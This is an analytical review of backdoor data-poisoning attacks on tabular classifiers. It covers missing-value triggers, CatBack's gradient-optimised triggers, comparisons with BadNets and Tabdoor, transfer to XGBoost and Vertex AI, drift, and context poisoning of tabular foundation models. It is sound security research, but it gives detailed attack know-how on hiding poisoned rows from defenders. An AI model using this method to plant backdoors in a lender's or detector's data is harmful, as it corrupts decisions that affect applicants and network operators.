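When 57% of a table's entries are missing, an attacker can easily hide a trigger made of missing entries, but the gaps have to be in plausible places. Random gaps at the right overall rate look wrong because hospital staff measure some things hourly and others once. Joe and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data, on genuine masks, which record which entries are missing. They set a cosine similarity threshold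 that half of all pairs of genuine masks exceeded, and 45% of pairs with one genuine and one generated mask also exceeded it.

That test shows a single generated mask looks plausible, but the attacker uses the same mask many times. Poisoning 2% of a training table of 15,000 patients would produce 300 records with identical masks. Two genuine patients are unlikely to match in all 816 entries unless their records are nearly empty, so a defender could find the poisoned records by counting duplicates. A smaller trigger, such as one missing blood test at a certain hour, would produce fewer exact duplicates but occur by chance more often.

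A trigger made of missing entries is harder to hide in many tables. If an online loan form requires every answer, any missing entry is suspicious. Values in different columns can also be missing together. In the original Adult Census Income table, occupation is nearly always missing when the type of employer is missing, so a row that lacks only the employer type would stand out.

Imputation can remove the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a blank housing status and the lender replaces blanks with the mode, "rents". A triggered row then looks like any other renter's, and the poisoned rows only make the model slightly more favourable to renters. The trigger survives if the lender adds a mask, a 0/1 column for "housing missing". It also survives if the lender treats "missing" as another category, which makes it a rare-category trigger. XGBoost can learn from missing values without a mask, because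 each split sends them down a branch chosen during training. Joe and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their attack is difficult against models that don't learn from masks. A defender can therefore block it by leaving out the mask, but may lose some accuracy.

### A trigger planted without the victim's table

Lv and colleagues (2023) attacked a trained model without adding poisoned rows to the victim's training table. As Tajalli and colleagues describe it, the attacker had a model trained on Adult Census Income but not the training data. The attacker took Forest Cover Type as a substitute, inserted fixed values for two Adult columns into 20% of its rows, changed those rows' labels to the target class and fine-tuned the model on the resulting table. The 20% is a share of the substitute table, so it isn't comparable to the poisoning rates above.

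One column was sex, which is categorical, and the other was "fnlwgt", a numerical survey weight that estimates how many people a row represents. Sex has only two values in this table, so by itself it would match far too many genuine people to work as a trigger, and the trigger probably depended mostly on the survey weight. A census agency calculates that weight, so the person described in the row couldn't choose it. The attacker also has to modify the trained model, but the attack leaves no altered rows in the original table for a defender to find.

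## One optimised trigger for numerical and categorical columns together

Attackers who count rare categories or rank columns by influence build a trigger one value at a time. CatBack uses gradients to compute all of its changes together, in numerical and categorical columns alike. Tajalli and colleagues presented the final version in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. The attack has six steps:

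1. Replace every category with a number based on how often it occurs.
2. Train a surrogate model on the resulting all-numerical table.
3. Pick the rows outside the target class that the surrogate places closest to it.
4. Search for a single list of shifts $\delta$, one per column, that moves those rows into the target class.
5. Add $\delta$ to a random sample of training rows and change their labels to the target class.
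6. Turn the numbers back into categories and release the table.

### Frequency codes

Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, introduced the formula for the first step. If $c_l$ rows have category $l$ and $c_{\max}$ rows have the most common category in that column, the code for $l$ is

$$r_l = \frac{c_{\max} - c_l}{c_{\max} - 1}$$

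The mode gets code 0, and a category that occurs only once gets code 1. In a large table, the code is approximately $1 - c_l/c_{\max}$, so a category half as common as the mode has a code near 0.5.

Dhurandhar and colleagues wanted to explain a model's decisions, not attack the model. They might, for example, look for a small change that would get a rejected loan approved. For this they needed a "least interesting" value in each column, and for categorical columns they chose the mode. Most people's health records don't mention cancer, so one that does stands out. Ordering categories by rarity makes sense for measuring how far a row departs from the ordinary, but it gives no reason to expect two equally common categories to affect a model in similar ways.

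Tajalli and colleagues work through a column with four categories that occur 50, 50, 30 and 20 times. Suppose these are the occupations clerk, driver, nurse and teacher.

| Occupation | Count | Code from the formula | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver | 50 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Nurse | 30 | 20/49 = 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Teacher | 20 | 30/49 = 0.612 | 0.612 |

Clerk and driver both start with code 0, so the attacker couldn't convert a 0 back into an occupation. To break the tie, he takes the smallest gap between different codes, here 0.204, and goes one decimal place past its first non-zero digit, which gives a spacing of 0.01. The tied categories keep their alphabetical order, so clerk stays at 0 and driver moves to 0.01. A lookup table records each occupation's code.

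This rule works less well when many rare categories tie. Suppose one device identifier occurs 1,001 times, another 501 times, and 500 others once each. The formula gives codes of 0, 0.5 and 1, and tied codes are again spaced 0.01 apart, so the 500 rare identifiers get codes from 1.00 to 5.99. Two of them can then be almost 5 apart, although the two most common identifiers are only 0.5 apart. This matters for click logs but probably not for the mixed tables that Tajalli and colleagues tested, whose columns have far fewer categories.

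### Accuracy with frequency codes

The attacker's surrogate must model the data reasonably well, so the codes mustn't lose much information. Tajalli and colleagues compared the codes with the two usual encodings on unpoisoned data. The table gives baseline accuracies in percent.

| Table | Model | One-hot | Ordinal | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | XGBoost | 85.9 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
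| | TabNet | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| | FT-Transformer | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| | SAINT | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| Bank Marketing | XGBoost | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| | TabNet | 84.3 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| | FT-Transformer | 83.6 | 87.0 | 82.2 |
| | SAINT | 84.6 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| Forest Cover Type | XGBoost | 96.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| | TabNet | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| | FT-Transformer | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| | SAINT | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.8 |

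They conclude that frequency encoding can compete with the other two or even surpass them, and the first claim is fair. Before rounding, frequency encoding beat one-hot encoding in three of the twelve cases and ordinal encoding in three others, but it never had the highest accuracy on its own and had the lowest in six. On Adult Census Income and Forest Cover Type, it was never more than about 0.5 percentage points below the best encoding.

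The clear exception is FT-Transformer on Bank Marketing, where frequency encoding was 4.8 points below ordinal encoding. Bank Marketing has only 2,233 test rows, so an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 0.75 points. Chance could explain most of the gaps on this table, but probably not the 4.8-point gap.

These accuracies also matter if the lender uses frequency encoding too, perhaps because it adds no columns and a transformer then needs no embedding layer for categories. The attacker could then skip step 6 and supply numbers directly. In the main version of the attack, the lender receives ordinary words and never learns about the codes. Tajalli and colleagues compare the attacker's lookup table to a secret key.

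### What a shift does to a category

After adding a shift to a code, the attacker clips the result to the column's range and rounds it to the nearest valid code. The table below shows the results of four shifts for the example.

| Original occupation | Code | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0 | clerk | clerk | clerk | clerk |
| Driver | 0.01 | clerk | clerk | clerk | clerk |
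| Nurse | 0.408 | nurse | nurse | driver | clerk |
| Teacher | 0.612 | teacher | nurse | nurse | clerk |

A shift changes a category only if it covers more than half the gap to the next code. The gap between nurse and driver is 0.398, so a shift of −0.15 moves the nurse's code to 0.258, which rounds back to nurse. A shift of −0.3 moves it to 0.108, which rounds to driver. Teachers become nurses at a shift just past −0.1. Drivers become clerks at almost any negative shift, but only because the two occupations happened to tie.

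The search can therefore change a categorical entry of $\delta$ many times without changing any row. When a row does change, its new category has a similar count to the old one but may have nothing else in common with it. For example, a shift of −0.3 changes teachers to nurses and nurses to drivers. If the lender's model rates nurses highly and drivers poorly, the same shift helps teachers and hurts nurses.

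Frequency encoding is ordinal encoding with the categories sorted by count and spaced unevenly. It has one advantage over alphabetical order: renaming "clerk" to "office clerk" can affect only the order of tied categories. But a value moving from teacher to driver still has to pass through nurse. The surrogate also has to make predictions at values such as 0.258, which appear in no training row.

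Dhurandhar and colleagues avoid that last problem by rounding before every query, so the model they explain receives only real categories. They also describe an alternative that doesn't order the categories. It represents each column by a set of probabilities, such as 60% clerk, 30% driver and 10% nurse, which an optimiser can adjust smoothly. It then draws real occupations with those probabilities and averages the model's outputs. They consider this approach better grounded in theory, but they used frequency codes in their experiments because sampling needs many more queries and one-hot columns can make the table very wide. Sampling would probably be practical for a backdoor attacker with a small table.

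### Searching for one list of shifts

Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker removes the rows already in the target class. For each remaining row $x_i$, he records $f_t(x_i)$, the probability that the surrogate gives to the target class $t$, and keeps the fraction $\mu$ of rows with the highest values. If a loan table has 7,000 rejected applications and $\mu = 0.2$, he keeps the 1,400 that the surrogate rates most likely to be approved. These rows need only a small change to reach the target class, so a low $\mu$ leads to smaller shifts. A high $\mu$ gives larger shifts that work on a wider variety of rows.

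Tajalli and colleagues used $\mu = 1$ for their main results, so the attacker keeps every row outside the target class and the ranking has no effect. Lower values made little difference on Adult Census Income. On Bank Marketing, FT-Transformer was easiest to attack with $\mu = 1$.

The attacker then looks for the vector $\delta$. For each row, he computes

$$\hat{x}_i = \text{clip}(x_i + \delta)$$

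where clipping replaces any value above a column's maximum with the maximum, and any value below its minimum with the minimum. Tajalli and colleagues describe the starting point of the search in different ways (a random sample of the data, or random numbers from a normal distribution), but in the experiments every entry of $\delta$ started at 0.

Suppose the search ends with a trigger that adds 9,000 to income, subtracts 12 from age and subtracts 0.3 from occupation. Incomes in the table go up to 120,000, and the youngest applicant is 21.

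| | Income | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 24,000 | 52 | nurse |
| With the trigger | 33,000 | 40 | driver |
| Second applicant | 118,000 | 25 | clerk |
| With the trigger | 120,000 | 21 | clerk |

The two triggered rows have no value in common, and the second applicant's occupation hasn't changed. A defender therefore can't search for one repeated combination, as they could with the fixed trigger of age 41, clerk and "with relatives". Using the backdoor also takes more work, because the attacker has to start from a full row, add the shifts, clip, and look up the resulting categories.

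The lender's model receives only the shifted row, and an application from a 40-year-old driver with an income of 33,000 contains no sign that it started out as a 52-year-old nurse's. If many genuine applicants with similar values are labelled "reject", their rows counteract the poisoned row during training. A vector of shifts can still succeed in two ways. It can move rows to where an unpoisoned model would approve them anyway, which is what the search optimises for. Or it can move them into a part of the table with few genuine rows, for instance at the limits of several columns at once, where the poisoned labels dominate. In the first case, CatBack's trigger would partly work as an adversarial example. Applying $\delta$ to unpoisoned models could have distinguished the two cases, but Tajalli and colleagues report no such test.

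The paper also describes the rounding in two inconsistent ways. In the main description, the attacker searches with continuous values and rounds each altered code afterwards, as in the occupation example. The printed algorithm instead rounds $\delta$ to a valid code at every step. Valid codes are never negative, so a shift of −0.3 would become 0 and no row could move to a more common category. Small positive steps would also round to 0. In a column with codes 0, 0.41 and 0.61, a single step would have to exceed 0.2 to avoid this. The two rules would produce very different triggers, and only the released code can show which one the experiments used.

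Finally, the attacker adds $\delta$ to randomly chosen training rows, relabels them and converts the table back into its original form. The victim can then encode the categories with any method. The experiments used ordinal encoding, so even a "white-box" victim trained on different numbers from those the attacker used to design the trigger.

### What the loss rewards

To find $\delta$, the attacker uses gradient descent to minimise the average of this loss over the picked rows:

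$$-\log f_t(\hat{x}_i) + \beta \lVert \hat{x}_i - \text{Mode}(X) \rVert_1 + \lambda \lVert \hat{x}_i - \text{Mode}(X) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the surrogate confidently predicts the target class. $\text{Mode}(X)$ is a row containing the most common value in each column. The second term adds up the absolute distances from those values, and the third adds up the squares of those distances. Tajalli and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1 in all experiments.

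They add the penalties to keep altered rows close to common values, which the formula does encourage. They also say the absolute-value term makes the trigger sparse, setting many entries of $\delta$ to exactly zero so that few columns change. That doesn't follow, because the loss never penalises $\delta$ itself.

An ordinary sparsity penalty, $\beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1$, grows as a shift moves away from zero in either direction, so an entry stays at zero unless changing it helps the attack more than it increases the penalty. In a categorical column, CatBack's penalty can fall as the shift moves away from zero. The mode has code 0 and every other category has a higher code, so a small negative shift moves all the other rows closer to the mode. The penalty then falls at a rate of $\beta$ times the share of rows outside the modal category. In the occupation example, that share is two thirds,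 and gradient descent would push the shift below zero even if occupation had no effect on loan decisions.

The column's contribution to the loss shows how large this effect is. The figures below are based on the values before rounding and on the assumption that the picked rows have the same mix of occupations as the whole table.

| Shift | Effect on occupation | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| +0.62 | everyone becomes a teacher, the rarest occupation | 0.099 |
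| 0 | nobody changes | 0.025 |
| −0.30 | teachers become nurses, nurses and drivers move down | 0.008 |
| −0.62 | everyone becomes a clerk | 0 |

The penalty is higher for leaving a categorical column unchanged than for overwriting it in every row. A large negative shift moves every row to the modal category, and because clipping stops the values at 0, making the shift larger than necessary adds no penalty. If the search followed only the penalties, it would set every categorical column to its mode. The resulting trigger would resemble Tabdoor's in-range trigger extended to all the categorical columns, so it would be far from sparse.

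Numerical columns have a similar problem. Ignoring clipping, the absolute-value penalty is lowest when the median of the shifted column equals the original mode, so a shift of zero is best only when the median and mode are equal. If the median income is 30,000 and the mode is 25,000, the penalty is lowest when every income is reduced by 5,000. In a column of measurements with many decimal places, the mode may be a value that happened to occur three times instead of two. Dhurandhar and colleagues used the median for numerical columns and kept the mode for categories.

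Their method uses one formula to find the plainest row that keeps its class, which penalises distance from the ordinary values, and another to find the smallest change that alters the class, which penalises $\delta$. CatBack's penalty has the first form, but Tajalli and colleagues expect it to limit the number of changes, as the second would.

How much this affected the actual triggers is unclear. The penalties are small next to the first term, which is 0.69 when the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 50%. Turning everyone into teachers would add 0.074 to the loss, and raising the target probability from 90% to 97% would offset that. So a useful shift towards a rare category could easily lower the total loss despite the penalty. The penalties matter most in columns that hardly affect the prediction, which a sparse trigger would leave alone anyway. A count of the columns changed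 by the finished triggers would answer the question directly, but Tajalli and colleagues don't report one.

The loss also only makes sense if the attacker first scales the numerical columns to roughly the same range as the codes. If he left income in dollars, its squared distance from the mode would run into the millions and outweigh everything else in the loss.

### Attack success by table, model and poisoning rate

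Tajalli and colleagues tested every possible target class at four poisoning rates. Because XGBoost has no gradients to follow, they designed its trigger on TabNet. The results vary most on the two smallest tables, which are also the ones with ordinary categorical columns. The figures are attack success rates in percent with $\mu = 1$.

| Table | Model | Target class (share of rows) | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
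|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | FT-Transformer | 76% | 96.85 | 97.10 | 98.17 | 98.96 |
| | | 24% | 98.50 | 99.62 | 99.77 | 100.0 |
| | SAINT | 76% | 90.99 | 98.11 | 99.55 | 99.91 |
| | | 24% | 92.35 | 93.38 | 78.84 | 95.55 |
| | TabNet | 76% | 97.39 | 97.62 | 96.53 | 98.42 |
| | | 24% | 82.60 | 97.11 | 100.0 | 98.27 |
| | XGBoost | 76% | 99.11 | 99.05 | 99.74 | 99.91 |
| | | 24% | 98.50 | 99.51 | 99.91 | 99.94 |
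| Bank Marketing | FT-Transformer | 53% | 87.33 | 95.75 | 99.96 | 100.0 |
| | | 47% | 98.52 | 99.91 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | SAINT | 53% | 96.33 | 98.88 | 100.0 | 99.96 |
| | | 47% | 10.00 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | TabNet | 53% | 91.27 | 89.57 | 96.78 | 98.30 |
| | | 47% | 84.73 | 88.22 | 97.49 | 96.95 |
| | XGBoost | 53% | 93.55 | 95.39 | 97.85 | 99.46 |
| | | 47% | 95.21 | 97.27 | 99.24 | 99.96 |

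The 10.00 for SAINT on Bank Marketing is almost certainly a misprint for 100.0. Every other success rate for this table corresponds to a whole number of rows out of 2,233. 223 successes would give 9.99% and 224 would give 10.03%, so 10.00% isn't possible.

A rate of 99.96% is one failure in 2,233 rows, so by the same arithmetic, Tajalli and colleagues must have included test rows that already belonged to the target class. Roughly half of the 2,233 rows didn't need to change class, which makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is.

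If the misprinted value should be 100.0, CatBack exceeded 90% in 13 of these 16 cases at a poisoning rate of 1%, which supports the paper's summary of "most cases". TabNet was the hardest model to attack on Bank Marketing, and CatBack stayed below 90% against it for both target classes at a rate of 2%.

Poisoning more rows didn't always raise the attack's success rate. SAINT's success rate on Adult Census Income fell from 93.38% to 78.84% when the poisoning rate rose from 2% to 5%, then recovered to 95.55% at a higher rate. This is probably variation between training runs, since it's hard to see why more poisoned rows would weaken the backdoor and then strengthen it. Tajalli and colleagues fixed no random seeds and give a single value for each case with no measure of spread, so differences of a few percentage points between results mean little.

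They also suggest that the attack on Bank Marketing works slightly better when the target is the larger class. The table shows the opposite for FT-Transformer and XGBoost, and only TabNet's results mostly support this suggestion.

On Forest Cover Type, the attack's success rate was at least 99.7% for all but one of the 112 combinations of model, target class and poisoning rate. The exception was 97.64%, on SAINT. On HIGGS, every model except SAINT reached at least 99.95%, and SAINT's lowest rate was 94.94%. Tajalli and colleagues also ran the attack on Poker Hand, which has ten classes, with success rates between 97.51% and 100%.

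On Credit Card Fraud, success rates were at least 99.82% with "legitimate" as the target, but a model that ignored the trigger would score about the same because 99.8% of payments are legitimate. The results with "fraud" as the target are more informative. The other three models had success rates of at least 99.87%, while TabNet ranged from 86.18% to 99.95%, with its lowest value at the highest poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues attribute TabNet's results to how few fraudulent payments the table contains.

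Clean accuracy mostly stayed close to the baseline. The trigger also carried over to models trained by Google's Vertex AI service. The outlier detectors and most of the model defences tested did not stop it.

### Comparison with BadNets and Tabdoor

Tajalli and colleagues compared the three attacks at a poisoning rate of 2%, with class 1 as the target. Their version of BadNets gave a random valid value to 8% of the columns, or one column in each of the two tables below. They print this share as 0.08%, but that is a slip, since 64 of the 784 pixels in their reference image is 8%. For Tabdoor, they set the three most important columns to their modes. These two attacks changed only numerical columns.

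| Table | Model | CatBack | BadNets | Tabdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | FT-Transformer | 99.62 | 86.79 | 15.16 |
| | SAINT | 93.38 | 87.76 | 17.49 |
| | TabNet | 97.11 | 53.02 | 2.02 |
| | XGBoost | 99.51 | 99.98 | 18.61 |
| Bank Marketing | FT-Transformer | 99.91 | 96.04 | 28.84 |
| | SAINT | 100.00 | 95.90 | 78.10 |
| | TabNet | 88.22 | 72.97 | 24.23 |
| | XGBoost | 97.27 | 99.73 | 99.31 |

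CatBack's largest leads were with TabNet on Adult Census Income, where it beat BadNets by 44 percentage points and Tabdoor by 95. On Bank Marketing, its largest lead over Tabdoor was 71 points. Tajalli and colleagues report that its largest lead over BadNets on this dataset was 16%, but the table shows 15.25 points.

Against XGBoost, BadNets, which puts a random value in one column, did slightly better than CatBack's optimised trigger on both tables. Tabdoor also did slightly better than CatBack on Bank Marketing. XGBoost was the only model for which the attacker had to design the trigger on a different model, which may have weakened CatBack a little. But a decision tree can isolate a single exact value with two tests, so an attacker who expects the victim to use boosted trees may not need an optimised trigger.

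The attacks nearly tied on the other three tables, where all but three success rates were at least 99.77%. Tabdoor reached 93.63% with SAINT on HIGGS. With TabNet on Credit Card Fraud, Tabdoor reached 97.26% and CatBack reached 95.15%, the lowest of the three attacks. Tajalli and colleagues conclude that these tables are easy to attack.

Tabdoor scored only 2% to 19% on Adult Census Income. About 24% of the people in the table already belong to the target class, those with incomes above $50,000. If the test included them, as it did on Bank Marketing, a model that ignored the trigger and classified everyone correctly would score about 24%, so Tabdoor's trigger seems to have pushed people out of the target class.

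The column modes may be the cause. Most people in this table have no capital gains, so the mode of that column is 0, and having no capital gains is evidence of a lower income. A trigger made of such values is therefore evidence against the attacker's target label. It may also match many genuine rows, most of them with the opposite label, and at a poisoning rate of 2% the attacker has only about 520 poisoned rows to outweigh them. Pleiter and colleagues found no such matches, but they used other tables (Forest Cover Type, HIGGS, LOAN and a catalogue of stars and galaxies). Tajalli and colleagues don't report how often the Tabdoor trigger matches genuine rows in Adult Census Income or Bank Marketing.

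The comparison also used a fairly weak version of Tabdoor, with column modes as trigger values. Pleiter and colleagues tried several in-range values and found that column minimums worked best, followed by maximums. With minimums, they reached success rates near 100% at poisoning rates of 0.4% or less in almost all cases. Modes needed up to 3% in most cases, but Pleiter and colleagues chose them because they expected common values to be harder to notice. At a 2% poisoning rate, an attacker using minimums might have come much closer to CatBack on Adult Census Income, though with a more noticeable trigger.

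CatBack's advantage over BadNets and Tabdoor could come from any of several differences between the attacks. BadNets changed one column and Tabdoor changed three, while CatBack could change all 12 columns of Adult Census Income or all 15 of Bank Marketing. CatBack was also the only attack that used gradients and the only one that altered categories. It also works well on HIGGS and Credit Card Fraud, which have no categorical columns. To find out what the categories contribute, Tajalli and colleagues would need to run CatBack on the mixed tables with every categorical entry of $\delta$ fixed at zero and compare the success rates.

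## Whether the trigger survives another model, another encoding or new data

The attacker designs the trigger on a surrogate model, but the lender decides which model to train, how to encode the categories and when to retrain. A backdoor transfers more easily than an adversarial example, which carries over only if two separately trained models share a weakness. The lender's model learns the backdoor trigger from the poisoned rows, so the surrogate only has to produce a trigger that other models can also learn to recognize.

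### How a decision tree isolates a trigger

The number of tests a decision tree needs to isolate a trigger depends on the encoding and on where the trigger's values lie in their columns. The table below uses the same ordinal codes for occupation as before (clerk 0, driver 1, nurse 2, teacher 3) and codes housing status as owns 0, rents 1 and with relatives 2.

| Trigger | Tests with ordinal codes | Tests with one-hot columns |
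|---|---|---|
| Income above any genuine income | 1 | 1 |
| Age 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Clerk | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse | 2 | 1 |
| Age 41, clerk, with relatives | 4 | 4 |
| Age 41, nurse, rents | 6 | 4 |

The code for nurse falls between two others, so the tree has to check that the value is above 1.5 and below 2.5. The code for clerk is at one end of the range and needs only one test. With one-hot encoding, one test is enough for any occupation.

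By default, XGBoost allows six tests from the top of a tree to a leaf, and the last trigger in the table could need all six. The tree can stop earlier if the first few tests already exclude nearly all genuine rows. Boosting can also split the trigger across several trees. One tree adds a little to the score for age 41, another for nurses and another for renters, and only rows with all three values reach "approve". The drawback for the attacker is that every nurse then gets a slightly better score.

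Tree-training algorithms also choose tests one at a time, according to how much each reduces the loss. The test "occupation above 1.5" leaves nurses and teachers together, so it may reduce the loss very little until a further test removes the teachers. A trigger value in the middle of a column's numeric order may therefore need more poisoned rows than one at either end. Some tree programs can split directly on categories, which removes this difference.

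CatBack adds shifts to a row's values, so poisoned rows often share no exact value that a tree can split on. Clipping partly offsets this, because when the shift is large it leaves poisoned rows together at the end of the column's range, where a single split can separate them if few genuine rows have such values.

### Triggers on XGBoost and DeepFM

Tajalli and colleagues designed CatBack's trigger on TabNet and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned table. On Adult Census Income and Bank Marketing, the attack success rate was higher on XGBoost than on TabNet in 15 of 16 comparisons. In the remaining comparison, the rate was 99.91% on XGBoost and 100% on TabNet.

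The trigger designed on TabNet worked better on XGBoost than on TabNet, but BadNets' random value did slightly better on XGBoost than the designed trigger. The high success rates on XGBoost are therefore probably due more to how easily boosted trees learn unusual values than to the search on TabNet. The results also cover only one pair of known models. It is an open question whether a trigger designed on TabNet would work on SAINT or FT-Transformer.

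An attacker who expects boosted trees can also compute triggers for them directly, without a neural surrogate, as Severi and colleagues did for LightGBM.

Tabdoor's fixed triggers depend less on any single model. Pleiter and colleagues chose the columns by averaging importance scores from XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and TabNet. Besides transformers, they attacked XGBoost and DeepFM, a model that combines a neural network with a factorization machine. Accuracy on clean data stayed close to the baseline for both.

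On XGBoost, most attacks reached 100% success at very low poisoning rates, with two exceptions. One was the attack on HIGGS with an out-of-range trigger, made of values that never occur in the chosen columns. Its success rate rose more slowly and reached 96% at a 1% poisoning rate. This is surprising because a single split should isolate an extreme value. One possible cause is that XGBoost can group a large column's values into bins and split only between bins, so a few poisoned rows could share the top bin with genuine rows. This explanation is uncertain because the clean-label attack on HIGGS also used an out-of-range value, and its success rate did not rise slowly.

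The other exception was the clean-label attack on Forest Cover Type, which reached only 83% at a poisoning rate printed as 0.4. If 0.4 is a fraction rather than a percentage, like the paper's other rates in this form, the attacker had to alter 40% of the target class, or about 2,430 rows.

DeepFM could handle only the tables with two classes, HIGGS and LOAN, and its results varied widely between runs. With the in-range trigger on LOAN at a poisoning rate of 3%, five runs gave success rates of 81%, 99%, 95%, 98% and 92%. Pleiter and colleagues suspect that the software's default settings caused the variation. The 18-point spread is also a reason for caution about CatBack's results, because CatBack gives one value per case.

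### Google's Vertex AI and the victim's encoding

The most realistic test against an unknown model used AutoML, a service on Google's Vertex AI platform that automatically prepares a customer's table and trains a model on it. Tajalli and colleagues gave it tables with 2% of the rows poisoned and class 1 as the attack's target class.

| Table | Baseline accuracy | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
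|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | 87.31 | 87.21 | 98.11 |
| Bank Marketing | 86.18 | 87.86 | 96.99 |
| Forest Cover Type | 96.19 | 97.33 | 100.0 |
| Credit Card Fraud | 99.95 | 99.97 | 100.0 |
| HIGGS | 76.97 | 76.63 | 100.0 |

The platform gave no warning about the data or the backdoor. Clean accuracy was higher than the baseline on three tables, by 1.7 percentage points on Bank Marketing. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the models, so the service probably trained somewhat different models each time. That variation could also have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

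Tajalli and colleagues don't state which model AutoML chose or how it encoded the categories. In their other experiments, CatBack still worked after one known change of encoding, from the attacker's frequency codes to the victim's ordinal codes, but they never compared attack success across encodings.

The attack may survive other encodings because the attacker releases a table with its categories written as ordinary words. A poisoned row therefore lists the same occupation, such as driver or nurse, however the lender encodes it. The encoding affects only how easily the model can isolate the trigger, and one-hot columns can make this easier for trees.

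A lender who uses frequency encoding would compute the codes from the poisoned table, so they would differ slightly from the attacker's. Tajalli and colleagues compared the codes for race and family relationship in Adult Census Income before and after poisoning and found that they were close.

### When the attacker holds a tenth of the table

A broker who supplies some of a lender's applications would hold much less than the full training set, so Tajalli and colleagues repeated the attack with the attacker holding only 10% of the data. The table compares attack success rates, in percent, at a poisoning rate of 2%.

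| Table | Model | Full table | 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | FT-Transformer | 99.62 | 90.63 |
| | SAINT | 93.38 | 93.35 |
| | TabNet | 97.11 | 88.15 |
| | XGBoost | 99.51 | 95.35 |
| Bank Marketing | FT-Transformer | 99.91 | 60.55 |
| | SAINT | 100.0 | 81.33 |
| | TabNet | 88.22 | 52.44 |
| | XGBoost | 97.27 | 82.69 |

On the three larger tables, every success rate was still above 99%. A tenth of HIGGS is about a million rows, which is plenty for training a surrogate, while a tenth of Bank Marketing is only about 1,100 rows.

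Tajalli and colleagues correctly conclude that the attack remains effective in most cases, but the Bank Marketing results are weaker than they look. A model that ignored the trigger would score near 47%, the target class's share of the table, so TabNet's 52.44% suggests its backdoor hardly worked.

A small sample is a particular problem for categorical triggers because it can miss rare categories. If an occupation has five rows in the full table, a random tenth of the table has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of containing none of them. The attacker then has no code for that occupation and can't use it in the trigger. The counts for other rare occupations will also be unreliable, and so will the order of their codes.

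The number of poisoned rows in this experiment is also unclear. If 2% refers to the whole training table, the attacker altered about 180 rows of Bank Marketing, a fifth of those he held. If it refers only to his share, he altered about 18, which would make him a much weaker attacker.

### Drift and retraining

Next year's loan applicants may differ from those in the training table. Tajalli and colleagues tested CatBack under two kinds of change in the data, using SAINT and TabNet on two tables.

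For the first test, they changed only the test rows. In each row they picked a random 25% of the columns and replaced the values with random draws from a normal distribution, kept within each column's range. For the second, they picked 25% of the columns once and altered them in every test row and in a random quarter of the training rows. Categorical columns received their least common value. Numerical values changed according to

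$$x' = (x + \alpha\sigma)(1 + \beta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the column's standard deviation and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are random numbers between 0.1 and 0.3. With $\sigma$ = 20,000 and both numbers at 0.2, an income of 50,000 becomes 64,800. They then retrained the model from scratch on the altered training table. The figures below are attack success rates in percent.

| Table | Model | No change | Altered test rows | Drift and retraining |
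|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | SAINT | 93.38 | 96.26 | 99.43 |
| | TabNet | 97.11 | 90.78 | 19.38 |
| Forest Cover Type | SAINT | 99.97 | 91.61 | 91.5 |
| | TabNet | 99.99 | 98.68 | 24.29 |

The backdoor still worked on the altered test rows, but the models had become nearly useless. A lender would probably withdraw a model this inaccurate even if it had no backdoor. Clean accuracy on Adult Census Income fell to about 69%, below the 76% that comes from always predicting the larger class. On Forest Cover Type, SAINT's accuracy was 49.7%, barely better than always predicting the most common cover type.

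The results for drift with retraining are more informative, because clean accuracy stayed between 84% and 92.3%. TabNet seems to have lost the backdoor. Its attack success rate on Adult Census Income was 19.38%, below the target class's 24% share of the table, so the trigger no longer shifted predictions toward that class. SAINT kept the backdoor on both tables.

Tajalli and colleagues suggest that scheduled retraining could remove triggers over time. But they never retrained on unchanged data, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of retraining from that of drift. They don't mention removing the poisoned rows before retraining, and SAINT's 99.43% suggests that the rows were still there. TabNet's backdoor may have failed because the randomly chosen columns included ones it relied on. Repeating the test with other columns would show whether SAINT is really more vulnerable.

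Whether retraining removes the backdoor depends on which rows the lender keeps. If the lender discards the old table and trains only on clean new applications, the model has no poisoned rows to learn the backdoor from. If it instead adds 10,000 clean rows to a 10,000-row table containing 200 poisoned ones, the poisoning rate only falls from 2% to 1%. At 1%, the CatBack attack's success rate mostly exceeded 90%.

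### Models that read the table at prediction time

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained mostly on synthetic tables and need no training on the lender's data. The lender gives the model past applications with their labels, called the context, along with each new application, and the model predicts the new application's class in a single pass without changing its parameters. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor by poisoning the context.

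In November 2026, Nassiri and colleagues tested this on two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, whose rows are either benign or malicious. Each context had 2,000 rows, half from each class. They put a trigger into some of these rows, labelled them "benign", and added the same trigger to malicious test rows. The attack success rate is measured only on malicious rows, so rows already in the target class can't inflate it.

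With 10 poisoned rows (0.5%), the averages over five trials were:

| Dataset | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 95.92% | 99.72% |
| N-BaIoT | 100% | 99.72% |

The attack works because a triggered test row resembles the poisoned rows in the trigger's columns, and the model gives similar rows more influence. If the model weighted every context row equally, 10 poisoned rows in 2,000 would have almost no effect. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack had a 100% success rate against both models at poisoning rates of 2% and above. Clean accuracy stayed above 99.8% even with 20% of the context poisoned.

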